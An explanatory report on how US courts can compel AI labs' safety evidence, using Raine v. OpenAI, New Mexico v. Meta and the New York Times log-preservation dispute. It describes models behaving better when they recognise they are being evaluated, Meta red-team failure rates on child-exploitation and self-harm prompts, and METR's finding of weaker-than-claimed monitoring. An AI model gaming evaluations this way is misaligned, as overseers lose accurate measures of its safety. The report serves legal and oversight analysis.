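# What internal safety evidence about an AI model a court can compel and understand

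## What is discovery, and what safety records does an AI lab hold?

Discovery is the stage before trial in an American civil lawsuit when each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. It exists because the side that must prove its case often does not have the evidence. A family whose son died after months of conversation with a chatbot may have his phone and account, but the company that built the chatbot has its pre-release test results, the messages in which managers argued over the release date, the instructions it gave the model, and the model itself.

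The first wrongful death claim against a chatbot company was filed in October 2024. By December 2026, dozens of similar suits were pending, most of them against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Much of what the plaintiffs can prove depends on what judges order the company to hand over.

### The rule and the tools

Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, governs the scope of discovery in federal court. A party may obtain any material that is relevant to a claim or defence, "proportional to the needs of the case", and not privileged. A privilege is a legal right to withhold certain communications, chiefly those with lawyers.

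Relevance depends on what the plaintiff pleads. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a suit against UnitedHealth over an algorithm the insurer used in deciding whether Medicare patients should receive care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth answered that the software only guided its doctors. But the patients' families had pleaded breach of contract, and the insurer's policies promised that a physician would decide, so the software's real role became the point in dispute.

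Proportionality requires the burden of producing evidence to fit its value to the case. Rule 26 lists six considerations: the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, the parties' relative access to the information, their resources, the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues, and whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit. In a death case against a large lab, the first four tend to favor the plaintiff from the start, so the parties mainly dispute the last two. A lab that claims electronic data is too costly to retrieve must prove it, and the judge may still order production for good cause. The judge must also limit requests that duplicate one another or that a cheaper source could satisfy.

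Cen and colleagues found that companies in AI cases make two kinds of objection, which correspond to this rule. They argue either that the other side has not shown it needs the material, or that producing it would be too expensive or too harmful to trade secrets or users' privacy.

Each side must hand over without being asked only the documents it may use to support its own case, so a lab can withhold a damaging report until somebody requests it. Plaintiffs usually request documents under Rule 34, which also covers inspecting, testing or sampling things. The request must describe what the plaintiff wants with reasonable particularity, which is hard for an outsider who does not know what the lab calls its tests or where it keeps them. Written questions under Rule 33 help a little with this problem.

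A deposition is sworn questioning of a witness before trial, usually limited to one day of seven hours. A plaintiff can depose the engineer who ran a test or the executive who approved a launch. Individual witnesses can say they do not know, so Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff name topics and requires the company to prepare a representative to testify on its behalf, using the information reasonably available to it. A sensible plaintiff's lawyer takes this kind of deposition early to learn which tests exist and who signs off on them, then drafts document requests based on the answers.

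Contractors who attacked the model to test it before release, independent evaluators and former employees also hold evidence. A plaintiff can subpoena these outsiders under Rule 45, though judges protect nonparties from burdensome requests more carefully than they protect parties. If anyone refuses, the plaintiff can file a motion to compel, but the lawyers must first try in good faith to resolve the dispute themselves. If the judge orders production, the losing side usually pays the cost of the motion, and a party that defies the order risks penalties as severe as losing the case by default.

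State courts, where most of the chatbot death suits are, have similar tools under other names. California's code calls the corporate representative in the federal rules a "person most qualified". Its definition of relevance is also somewhat wider, covering the subject matter of the case and anything reasonably likely to lead to admissible evidence. Lawyers for the California families predicted discovery of "terabytes of electronically stored data" and depositions of numerous company and expert witnesses in their memorandum asking for coordination, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026).

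### Obtaining a record, showing it to a jury, and proving something with it

Whether a plaintiff can obtain a record, whether a jury may see it, and what it proves are three separate questions, though public argument about these cases tends to treat them as one. To illustrate the difference, suppose that a lab's testers write a memo in March reporting that the model stops directing a suicidal user towards help in very long conversations. The lab releases the model in May, and a user dies in December.

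The family can almost certainly obtain the memo. It is relevant, it costs nothing to produce, and Rule 26 allows a party to obtain information even if it is not admissible as evidence.

The judge decides under the rules of evidence whether the jury sees the memo. It must bear on a fact that matters to the case, and the judge can exclude it if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The rule against hearsay will seldom keep it out, because an employee's statement about their own work counts as the employer's statement when it is used against the employer. If the lab fixed the fault in January, the family could obtain the records of the fix, but federal law bars using them to prove negligence or a defect (California's equivalent bar does not reach strict liability claims). If a record needs a specialist to interpret it, the rules on expert evidence also apply.

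The memo is strong evidence that the lab knew of the risk before release, but much weaker evidence that this user died because of it. He may have talked to a later version of the model, or only in short sessions.

Public access is a separate matter from discovery. The December 2026 order on the Tumbler Ridge school shooter's chat logs concerned sealing, which means keeping a document filed in court out of public view. Newspapers reported it as an order to release the logs.

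### What a plaintiff has to prove

The suits against OpenAI mostly make long-established kinds of legal claims. MLex's case summary, *OpenAI*, lists the claims brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide. They allege strict liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn. They also sue for wrongful death and under California's unfair competition law.

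In California, a plaintiff can pursue a design defect claim by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The coordinated plaintiffs allege that these features are defects: persistent memory of intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy (a tendency to mirror and affirm whatever the user feels), and a push towards ever longer conversations. Naming these features makes the records about them relevant, including internal debate about how long users stay in a conversation, which would be hard to demand in a case about bad tax advice.

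To prove failure to warn, a plaintiff must show that the developer knew of a risk, or could have known of it given the science of the time, and gave no warning or an inadequate one. To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused harm as a result. Whether the developer breached that duty depends on what a reasonably careful developer would have done.

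Strict liability applies to products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. According to slides from George Mason University (2026) on chatbot liability, the label "product" brings a developed body of law that some would call "highly punitive". Winning this argument would remove the claims against OpenAI that do not depend on fault, but it would leave negligence. Negligence is entirely about the company's own conduct, so its internal deliberations would be plainly relevant in discovery.

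Causation is probably the hardest element to prove. The plaintiff has to show that the model's design led it to produce certain words, and that those words led to the death. Developers argue that a language model works by complex and probabilistic processes, so it may be very difficult to attribute one answer to one design flaw (eDiscovery Today, 2026). The defence can also attribute the death to other causes in the person's life, or to a killer's own choice. In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

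To win punitive damages, which punish the defendant and do not compensate the plaintiff, a plaintiff must also prove the defendant's state of mind. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. Against a corporation, the plaintiff must trace that state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent, so a tester's worry is not enough. These requirements explain much about how lawyers draft the complaints. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven suits claiming that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Fortune (2025) reported that the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "personally overrode safety objections".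 Both claims are unproven, and only internal company records could establish them.

State attorneys general sue on different grounds. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge in the eight suits state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026 is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. To prove deception, a state compares what the company published with what its staff had found, often without having to prove what caused any one death.

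### The records

An AI lab's safety records are spread across test databases, chat channels, code repositories and the inboxes of people who have since left. The table lists each kind of record and the element of a legal claim it bears on most directly.

| Record | What it is | Where it bears most |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Scores from planned tests of what a model can do or how it behaves | Design defect; what the lab knew before release |
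| Red-team records | Transcripts and reports of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, so as to find its weaknesses | Failure to warn; whether the harm was foreseeable |
| Launch approvals | Sign-offs on a release, with any objections and the replies to them | Negligence; state of mind for punitive damages |
| Incident reports | Internal accounts of harmful events after release | Failure to warn; negligence in leaving the product unchanged |
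| Output logs | Stored records of what users typed and what the model answered | Causation |
| Moderation records | Flags that software or staff put on a user's conversations, and any ban or report to police that followed | What the lab knew about one particular person; duty to act |
| Training data | The text and other material from which the model learned, including human ratings of its answers | Design defect, as the possible origin of a behaviour |
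| System prompts | Standing instructions that the company gives the model before a user types anything | Design defect; whether a cheap change would have made the product safer |
| Written behaviour rules | Documents that set out how the company wants the model to act | Negligence, as the company's own standard; deception |
| Code | The software that trains the model, runs it and filters its answers | Design defect; which safeguards existed and whether they were switched on |
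| Weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | Causation, by running the same model again under changed conditions |
| Interpretability findings | Research results that explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | Design defect; in principle, causation |

Some of these records are much harder to understand than others. A lawyer can understand a launch approval in an afternoon, but a plaintiff needs experts and computing power to learn anything from a model's weights. Cen and colleagues count expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure among AI companies' seven advantages over their opponents in court, along with models, data, documentation and logs. They also argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another, so a company unwilling to disclose its source code might offer design documents, internal test results or supervised testing instead.

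Lawyers expect plaintiffs to begin with documents in plain English. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists safety evaluations, red-teaming records, communications about the product roadmap, and model cards, which developers publish at release to summarize a model's tests and limits.

Moderation records matter most where the user went on to hurt someone else. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, but she opened another. Altman later apologised to the town because the company had not alerted the police. The victims' case depends on who at the company saw what before the ban, and why nobody called the police.

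### The main suits in December 2026

- The coordinated California suits, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, mostly allege that ChatGPT drove users to suicide or other self-harm. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 of them on 1 December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco.
- In the Tumbler Ridge suits, survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in federal court in California over the shooting of February 2026, in which eight people died. OpenAI has asked for dismissal. On 3 December, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the chat logs sealed.
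- In the Florida State University suit, a widow alleges in federal court in Florida that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack of April 2025 that killed her husband. OpenAI has moved to dismiss, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers her reply.
- *New Mexico v. Meta* is a state's suit over the safety of children on Meta's services, and it brought internal chatbot test results into the open. Bernard and Hendrix mention a landmark settlement between Meta and state attorneys general in August 2026; whether it disposed of New Mexico's case is unclear.

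The California group has nearly tripled since February 2026, when a judge coordinated the first twelve suits. By August it had a court-approved team of lead lawyers and a second corporate defendant, Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Because Microsoft is a party, the plaintiffs can send it ordinary document requests without a subpoena. Florida's suit of June 2026 and the eight that followed in October mean that nine state courts will also be considering much the same claims in parallel.

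### Why many cases end before discovery

A plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before obtaining useful evidence through discovery. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. OpenAI filed dozens of these motions in the Tumbler Ridge cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). One argument is that the claims belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Another is that conversations with an AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). If either argument succeeds, the plaintiffs may never obtain the company's files through the American court.

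A plaintiff's federal complaint must already contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, but those facts may be inside the company. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22" because the plaintiff needs information to justify access, and the company need not provide it until access is justified. I think the phrase fits some AI cases better than others.

Families in the chatbot suits often have access to the user's account, so they can quote the conversations in the complaint. The father of Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon, counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his son's sessions. People shot by a stranger who had talked to ChatGPT start their suits without the shooter's conversations.

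Even a case that will survive can be delayed for months. The coordination order of February 2026 stayed all twelve California suits and barred discovery motions until a trial judge took over, although it still required the lawyers to keep negotiating over requests already made. Federal judges may pause discovery while a motion to dismiss is pending, but they do not always agree to delay a case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that related cases in state court were not enough reason to dismiss or stay a federal suit over the Connecticut killing.

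Many of the remaining cases settle. Cen and colleagues observe that when court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws in a system, the parties often settled, so the strongest evidence may be the least likely to reach a jury. A company can also settle earlier, before it has produced much evidence. The October 2024 suit against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, ended this way when the company and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with several others. Settlement talks can also fail. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed 30 new Tumbler Ridge suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

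Arbitration moves a dispute from court to a private decision-maker, generally with less discovery and no public file. Consumer terms of service often require it, but the clause binds people who agreed to it, and companies cannot always extend it further. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California refused to send the users' claims to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim. A pupil shot at school has not accepted OpenAI's terms of service, and neither has a state attorney general. In most states, the attorney general can also demand documents by investigative subpoena before filing suit, and so may read a lab's files without first defeating a motion to dismiss.

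## Can a court get test results and red-team records, and what do they prove?

Courts can usually get a lab's test results and red-team records. A lab tests a model to decide whether to release it, and the resulting scores, transcripts and reports are ordinary business documents, like a carmaker's crash-test records. No special rule shields them from discovery. Work-product protection covers material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, not tests the lab would have run anyway. The law is less clear when lawyers direct the red teaming.

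It is harder to say what the records prove. The failure rate in a red-team exercise is quite different from the failure rate in ordinary use, and lawyers on both sides have reasons to obscure the difference.

### Objections to handing over test records

Labs object mostly to the scope of a request. A chatbot with one name may have run on a dozen successive versions of a model, and the lab will argue that only tests of the version used by the user in the case are relevant. Makers of cars and machines have long made the same argument. Judges commonly order records on other product models that share the disputed feature, because a fault in an earlier model can show that the maker knew of the danger, and a safer later model can show that a better design was possible. A family suing over sycophancy would therefore ask for sycophancy tests on neighbouring versions, but not for tests of, say, whether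 the model helps with chemical weapons.

The lab has a better argument about unreleased products, since a product that never launched cannot have hurt anyone. But if an unreleased product shared its underlying model with a chatbot already on the market, its tests bear on what the company knew about both.

The burden of producing test records depends on what the plaintiff requests. A lab can send a finished report in a minute, but the raw transcripts behind it may contain millions of answers, so the lab could reasonably offer a sample or only the tests on one subject. The lab has little basis for objecting on privacy grounds, because testers wrote the prompts and the transcripts contain few private conversations of real users.

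### New Mexico v. Meta

Meta raised several of these objections in New Mexico and lost. The state's original complaint, from December 2023, concerned recommendation algorithms, addictive features and sexual predators. By autumn 2025 the attorney general, Raúl Torrez, also wanted records about Meta's AI chatbots. Meta objected in October that chatbots were irrelevant and outside the case, and that producing the records was "entirely infeasible" with two months left for discovery and four until trial. Torrez won at a hearing on 7 November, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025), though it was not yet clear which records Meta would have to produce.

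That uncertainty led to further disputes. Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* describes two later motions in which the state alleged that Meta was still withholding chatbot records. The state also complained that Meta would not agree to a subpoena for Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher who claimed that the company's legal team had interfered with its child safety research. Meta's lawyers replied that these demands went beyond the court's earlier order. A plaintiff who wins a motion to compel should expect such disputes and ask the judge to name the records precisely.

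LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* reports that Mark Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to chatbot companions after safety staff warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions, according to internal messages made public in January 2026. The same month, Meta asked the judge to forbid any mention of chatbots at the trial. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who had once defended Meta, called such requests "quite aggressive" in Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026).

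Chatbots still came up at the trial. In February 2026 Damon McCoy, a New York University professor, testified about a Meta red-team report dated 6 June 2025. The state had engaged him as an expert and given him documents from discovery. Meta's testers had tried to provoke a chatbot product into giving forbidden answers. They recorded failures in 66.8% of the tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% of those on sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* explains that a failure meant a breach of Meta's own content policies.

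Meta replied that red teaming deliberately seeks out failures, so a high failure rate is expected, and that it had not launched the product. But McCoy read the report as describing a product already in use. Axios adopted Meta's description of the product as unreleased in its headline, *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026).

If the product was in use, the test report is evidence that Meta exposed children to a danger it had measured, but if Meta held the product back, the report is evidence that it acted as a careful company should. The report's percentages are the same in both cases, so a plaintiff should also request the release logs, launch approvals and version number of the tested model, which would settle the dispute.

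On 24 March, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, in part by hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation, according to Associated Press' *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026). The jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, according to Lee's (2026) report on the closing arguments, *One in three teens ‘experienced problematic use’ of Meta platforms*. The state reached that figure by multiplying the same maximum by 208,700 users under 18 and by two legal counts.

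A second phase followed in May without a jury. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment. He also ordered it to stop minors in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized exchanges with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using the chatbots to simulate such exchanges with a minor. Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures (Huamani and Schuettler, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would appeal, although its settlement with state attorneys general the same month may have changed that. Torrez is preparing to sue an AI company over a chatbot that he says children have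 become emotionally attached to.

There is little evidence that the red-team report led to this result. Juries do not give reasons, and this one heard six weeks of testimony, most of it about social media. In the written findings, the judge relied on McCoy for the addictive design of features such as autoplay and endless scroll, but cited another expert, Brian Levine, for the finding that adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots to create sexualized interactions.

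The state's claim was also easier to prove than a bereaved family's would be, because the state did not have to link a specific conversation to a specific injured child. The judge told the jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the platforms because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if informed.

The judge's findings include an older internal test that is much easier to interpret. In June 2019, Meta staff examined which accounts Instagram was recommending to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes, and found that 26% of those accounts belonged to teenagers. The figure measured recommendations that the live service had actually made, so no one had to estimate how often real users resemble testers.

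Judge Biedscheid, however, rejected an argument close to Meta's defence of its red-team results. He wrote that Meta seemed surprised that people were not using its chatbots as instructed, although it had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools. He considered malicious and mischievous use "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". If other judges agree, a lab will not be able to dismiss a red-team result merely because the testers behaved badly, since some of its users will too, although a red-team report cannot show how many.

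### How to read a failure rate

The 66.8% figure means that the chatbot gave a dangerous answer in about two out of three tests, which the testers had picked because they were good at making it fail. A juror may well mistake this for the rate in ordinary use. Estimating that rate also requires knowing how often real conversations resemble the tests.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 conversation in 2,000 resembles the test prompts and that the chatbot never fails in any of the others. The overall failure rate is then 1/2,000 × 0.668, or about 1 failure in 3,000 conversations. The company's lawyer can correctly tell the jury that more than 99.9% of conversations are harmless. If the product handles ten million conversations a day (also invented), the plaintiff's lawyer can reply, also correctly, that it fails more than 3,000 times a day.

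In a death case, the relevant number is the failure rate within the kind of conversation the testers were imitating, because the person who died had that kind of conversation. Neither figure measures that rate exactly. It could be much nearer to 66.8% than to 1 in 3,000, but it could also be well below 66.8%, because testers use tricks that a distressed teenager would not think of. The most useful evidence would be a test with prompts written the way such users write, and a plaintiff should ask whether the lab ever ran one.

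Test results have sampling error because testers try only some of the possible prompts. Assuming again that they used 500, the 95% margin of error for Meta's 66.8% is 1.96 × √(0.668 × 0.332 / 500), or about 4 percentage points either way, so the true rate for prompts of that kind would probably be between 63% and 71%. With 50 prompts, the margin would be 13 points. If each category had 500 prompts, the difference between Meta's 66.8% and 63.6% could easily be chance, but the difference between 66.8% and 54.8% almost certainly could not.

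This formula assumes that each prompt is an independent trial, but testers often write a few scenarios and then vary the wording. If the 500 prompts were 20 scenarios with 25 variations each, and all the variations of a scenario succeeded or failed together, the margin would be about 20 points. An expert who sees only the final report may be unable to tell whether the prompts were independent.

**Grader error.** Labs often use another language model to judge whether each answer broke the rules, because human graders are slow and expensive. Suppose the grader catches 95% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. If the true failure rate is 60%, the measured rate will be 59%, a negligible difference. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate will be 5.9%, and about five out of six flagged answers will have broken no rules. Grader error therefore does little to undermine a very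 bad result like Meta's, but it can make a fairly safe model look several times worse than it is.

The meaning of a test result also depends on how the testers defined a failure. Lee reports that a lawyer for New Mexico told the jury Meta's own research had found "problematic use" among one in three teenagers. The judge cited an internal Meta presentation from August 2022 that put the share of teenage Instagram users with behaviours associated with problematic use at 18.3%. Without the underlying definitions, nobody can tell whether the two figures conflict.

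A company's published rates can mislead in the other direction. Nathaniel Lubin, another expert in the New Mexico case, testified that Meta's public enforcement reports measure how well the company deals with the problems it can detect, not how often teenagers encounter harmful material. The judge agreed that the reports were not enough to inform the public about the risks.

A test may not have covered the version of the chatbot that the user had. A chatbot consists of a model, a system prompt, filters and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations. Testers sometimes attack the bare model to see what it does without protection, and a high failure rate in that test is weak evidence about the finished product. The lab also can't defend itself with a low failure rate from a test with every filter on if it added those filters after the user died. The lab should be able to match versions to dates,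 and its corporate representative is the obvious person to ask.

Test prompts often look artificial, and some models have written in their reasoning that they are probably being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will make it look safer than it is, which weakens a lab's argument that its product passed. If the lab kept the model's written reasoning, an expert can search it for such remarks, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

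To check the test results, an expert needs the prompts, the complete answers, the grader's instructions, the number of attempts at each prompt, and the exact version and settings of the tested product. A plaintiff who asks just for "the red-team report" may get only a table of percentages.

These problems matter little when the question is what the lab knew. One genuine transcript of the model coaching a pretend teenager towards suicide is enough to show that the lab knew this could happen, however often it does.

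### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, after he died by suicide at 16. Only OpenAI's test records could prove their allegations, and they had not seen any when they sued. They allege that OpenAI cut short safety testing of GPT-4o before its release in May 2024, and that in February 2025, about two months before Adam's death, it loosened the rules on how the model should respond to users who talk about suicide. They also allege that OpenAI could have blocked such conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they point out in the complaint that the company already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

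The rule change is the easier allegation to support, because OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour and anyone can compare the old text with the new. But that comparison doesn't show whether the model's behaviour changed. The best evidence of that would be results from running the same suicide prompts on the versions from before and after February. If OpenAI ran such a test and the later version did worse, the results are strong evidence for the family. If OpenAI changed the rules and never ran one, that also helps the family, because a jury could decide that a careful developer would have checked.

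Proving that the testing was too short is harder, because a test that nobody ran leaves no results. The family would need the original test plan to compare with what the staff completed, and the messages in which people argued about the schedule. They would also need some reason to think that the missing tests would have found this fault. Later tests could provide that reason if they revealed the same failure in the same model. OpenAI can answer that any test from May 2024 concerned an early version of GPT-4o, and that the company updated the model several times before Adam died.

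OpenAI's formal answer, in November 2025, focused on causation. The company called the death a tragedy but said ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

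That last figure needs to be read as carefully as Meta's percentages. A hundred referrals would be impressive in 110 conversations about suicide, but much less so in several thousand messages, particularly if the chatbot also gave harmful advice. The complete chat history would show how often the chatbot made referrals and what else it said, which test records would not. Test records might still show whether the lab knew that its model could offer a helpline number and then continue the conversation.

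Raine is now one of the 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco. The judge ordered the coordination partly to handle discovery that the cases share, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). A single set of test records could therefore serve every family. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the families have obtained OpenAI's internal test results, so their claims about the testing remain allegations.

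### Evidence of later fixes

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. Bloomberg Law reported that the plans included better content blocking and easier access to emergency services. A plaintiff's lawyer would want to present such a post to the jury as an admission of fault.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits this tactic. When a party takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the other side cannot use that measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The main reason for the rule is that companies would have a motive to leave dangerous products as they were if every repair counted as an admission of fault.

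A judge may still admit evidence of a fix for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it. If an engineer testifies that no one could have built a reliable block on self-harm conversations in early 2025, the plaintiff could show that the company built one that autumn. Defence lawyers often concede feasibility to keep this evidence out.

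The plaintiff can still obtain the records of a fix in discovery, which may include the test results that prompted it. Those results may be admissible even when the fix is not. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopter Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court held that the rule on later repairs did not cover tests that a manufacturer ran after a crash, because a test is not itself a repair. By that reasoning, a lab that evaluates its model after a death probably can't keep the scores from the jury, even though it can exclude the resulting update.

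The rule applies only to measures taken after the injury in the case, which causes a complication peculiar to products that change every few weeks. The coordinated suits involve deaths on different dates. The rule would cover a September 2025 update in the case of someone who died in April, but someone who died in December was injured after the update, so that family could use it freely.

Those suits are in state court, where California's rule applies. Because that rule does not bar evidence of later changes in strict liability claims, a jury might hear about an update as evidence that the earlier design was defective, and then be told to ignore it when deciding whether OpenAI was negligent. It is unclear how well jurors can follow such an instruction.

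Later fixes can also influence what a judge orders after the plaintiff wins. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit. The judge barred Meta for five years from weakening those protections without the state's agreement or the court's permission. He did not treat the improvements as proof of earlier fault.

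### Whether a summary is enough

A lab that does not want to produce its raw test records may offer a summary instead, such as its published model card or risk report. A recent review suggests that judges should be careful about accepting this offer, even though it costs little and avoids an argument about trade secrets.

In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had claimed that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims it did not intend was low. METR saw examples that do not appear in the public version, and these led it to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

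METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but the withheld examples changed the reasons for believing this. METR thought the models were safe mainly because their abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reasons behind a safety conclusion can matter more to a court than the conclusion itself. A company whose product was safe only because it was not yet very capable has not shown that it took proper care. METR's staff are specialist evaluators, and even they judged the monitoring too favourably from the public evidence, so a judge or a plaintiff's lawyer would be unlikely to do better.

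A judge can guard against this without ordering the lab to produce everything. The plaintiff's expert could draw a random sample of a few hundred transcripts from the tests behind the summary, grade them again, and compare the results with the lab's figures. This would put little burden on the lab. If the results differed from the lab's figures by more than chance would explain, the plaintiff would have a good argument for obtaining the rest.

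## Can a court get user conversations and monitoring records, and what if they were deleted?

Output logs show how a model behaved with real people, while test records show only how it behaved when testers provoked it. A court can order a lab to produce these logs and its safety monitoring records. In the largest dispute so far, OpenAI had to produce its logs despite users' privacy, though privacy did affect the form in which it produced them.

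That dispute is a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, other publishers and authors brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles them together. The publishers claim, among other things, that ChatGPT repeats their articles to its users. They needed to see ordinary conversations to find out how often this happens. A family trying to show how often ChatGPT encourages suicidal users would need the same kind of evidence.

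### The order to stop deleting chats

ChatGPT users can delete their conversations, and OpenAI's lawyers have told the court that the company keeps deleted material for another 30 days. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve its logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in charge of discovery, refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without a court order.

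In *Order*, Wang (2025) therefore told OpenAI on 13 May to "preserve and segregate" all output log data it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

The preservation order lasted four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the duty as of 26 September, with both sides' agreement. OpenAI agreed to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

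The stored data could matter to people outside the copyright case. If a Californian teenager deleted his chats in July 2025, OpenAI should still have them. His family would have to ask the judge in their own case for access, because the agreement covers only the publishers. They might also find nothing, since the publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs despite the order.

### From 120 million conversations to 20 million

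OpenAI retains tens of billions of logs. In July 2025 the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. In October, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work.

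OpenAI had defended its sampling method with Cochran's formula, a standard way to calculate the size of a random sample: n = z²p(1−p)/e², where p is the expected proportion, e is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A sample of 9,604 conversations is enough to estimate a proportion near one half to within one percentage point, even if the full archive holds billions.

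Estimating how often a rare event happens requires a far larger sample. Suppose ChatGPT copied an article in one conversation in a million. A sample of 20 million would contain about 20 examples, and the estimated rate could be wrong by about 44% in either direction. With 120 million logs, the error would fall to about 18%. The publishers therefore had a statistical reason to ask for more, although 20 million was enough to show whether copying happened at all.

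Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She noted that a California judge had ordered Anthropic to produce a complete sample of 5 million records in a suit by music publishers. OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and, before she ruled on that request, filed objections with the district judge, Sidney Stein. After Wang refused, OpenAI (2025) argued in an updated memorandum to Stein that disclosure on this scale was "irreconcilable" with proportionality. Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

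### Why the privacy objections failed

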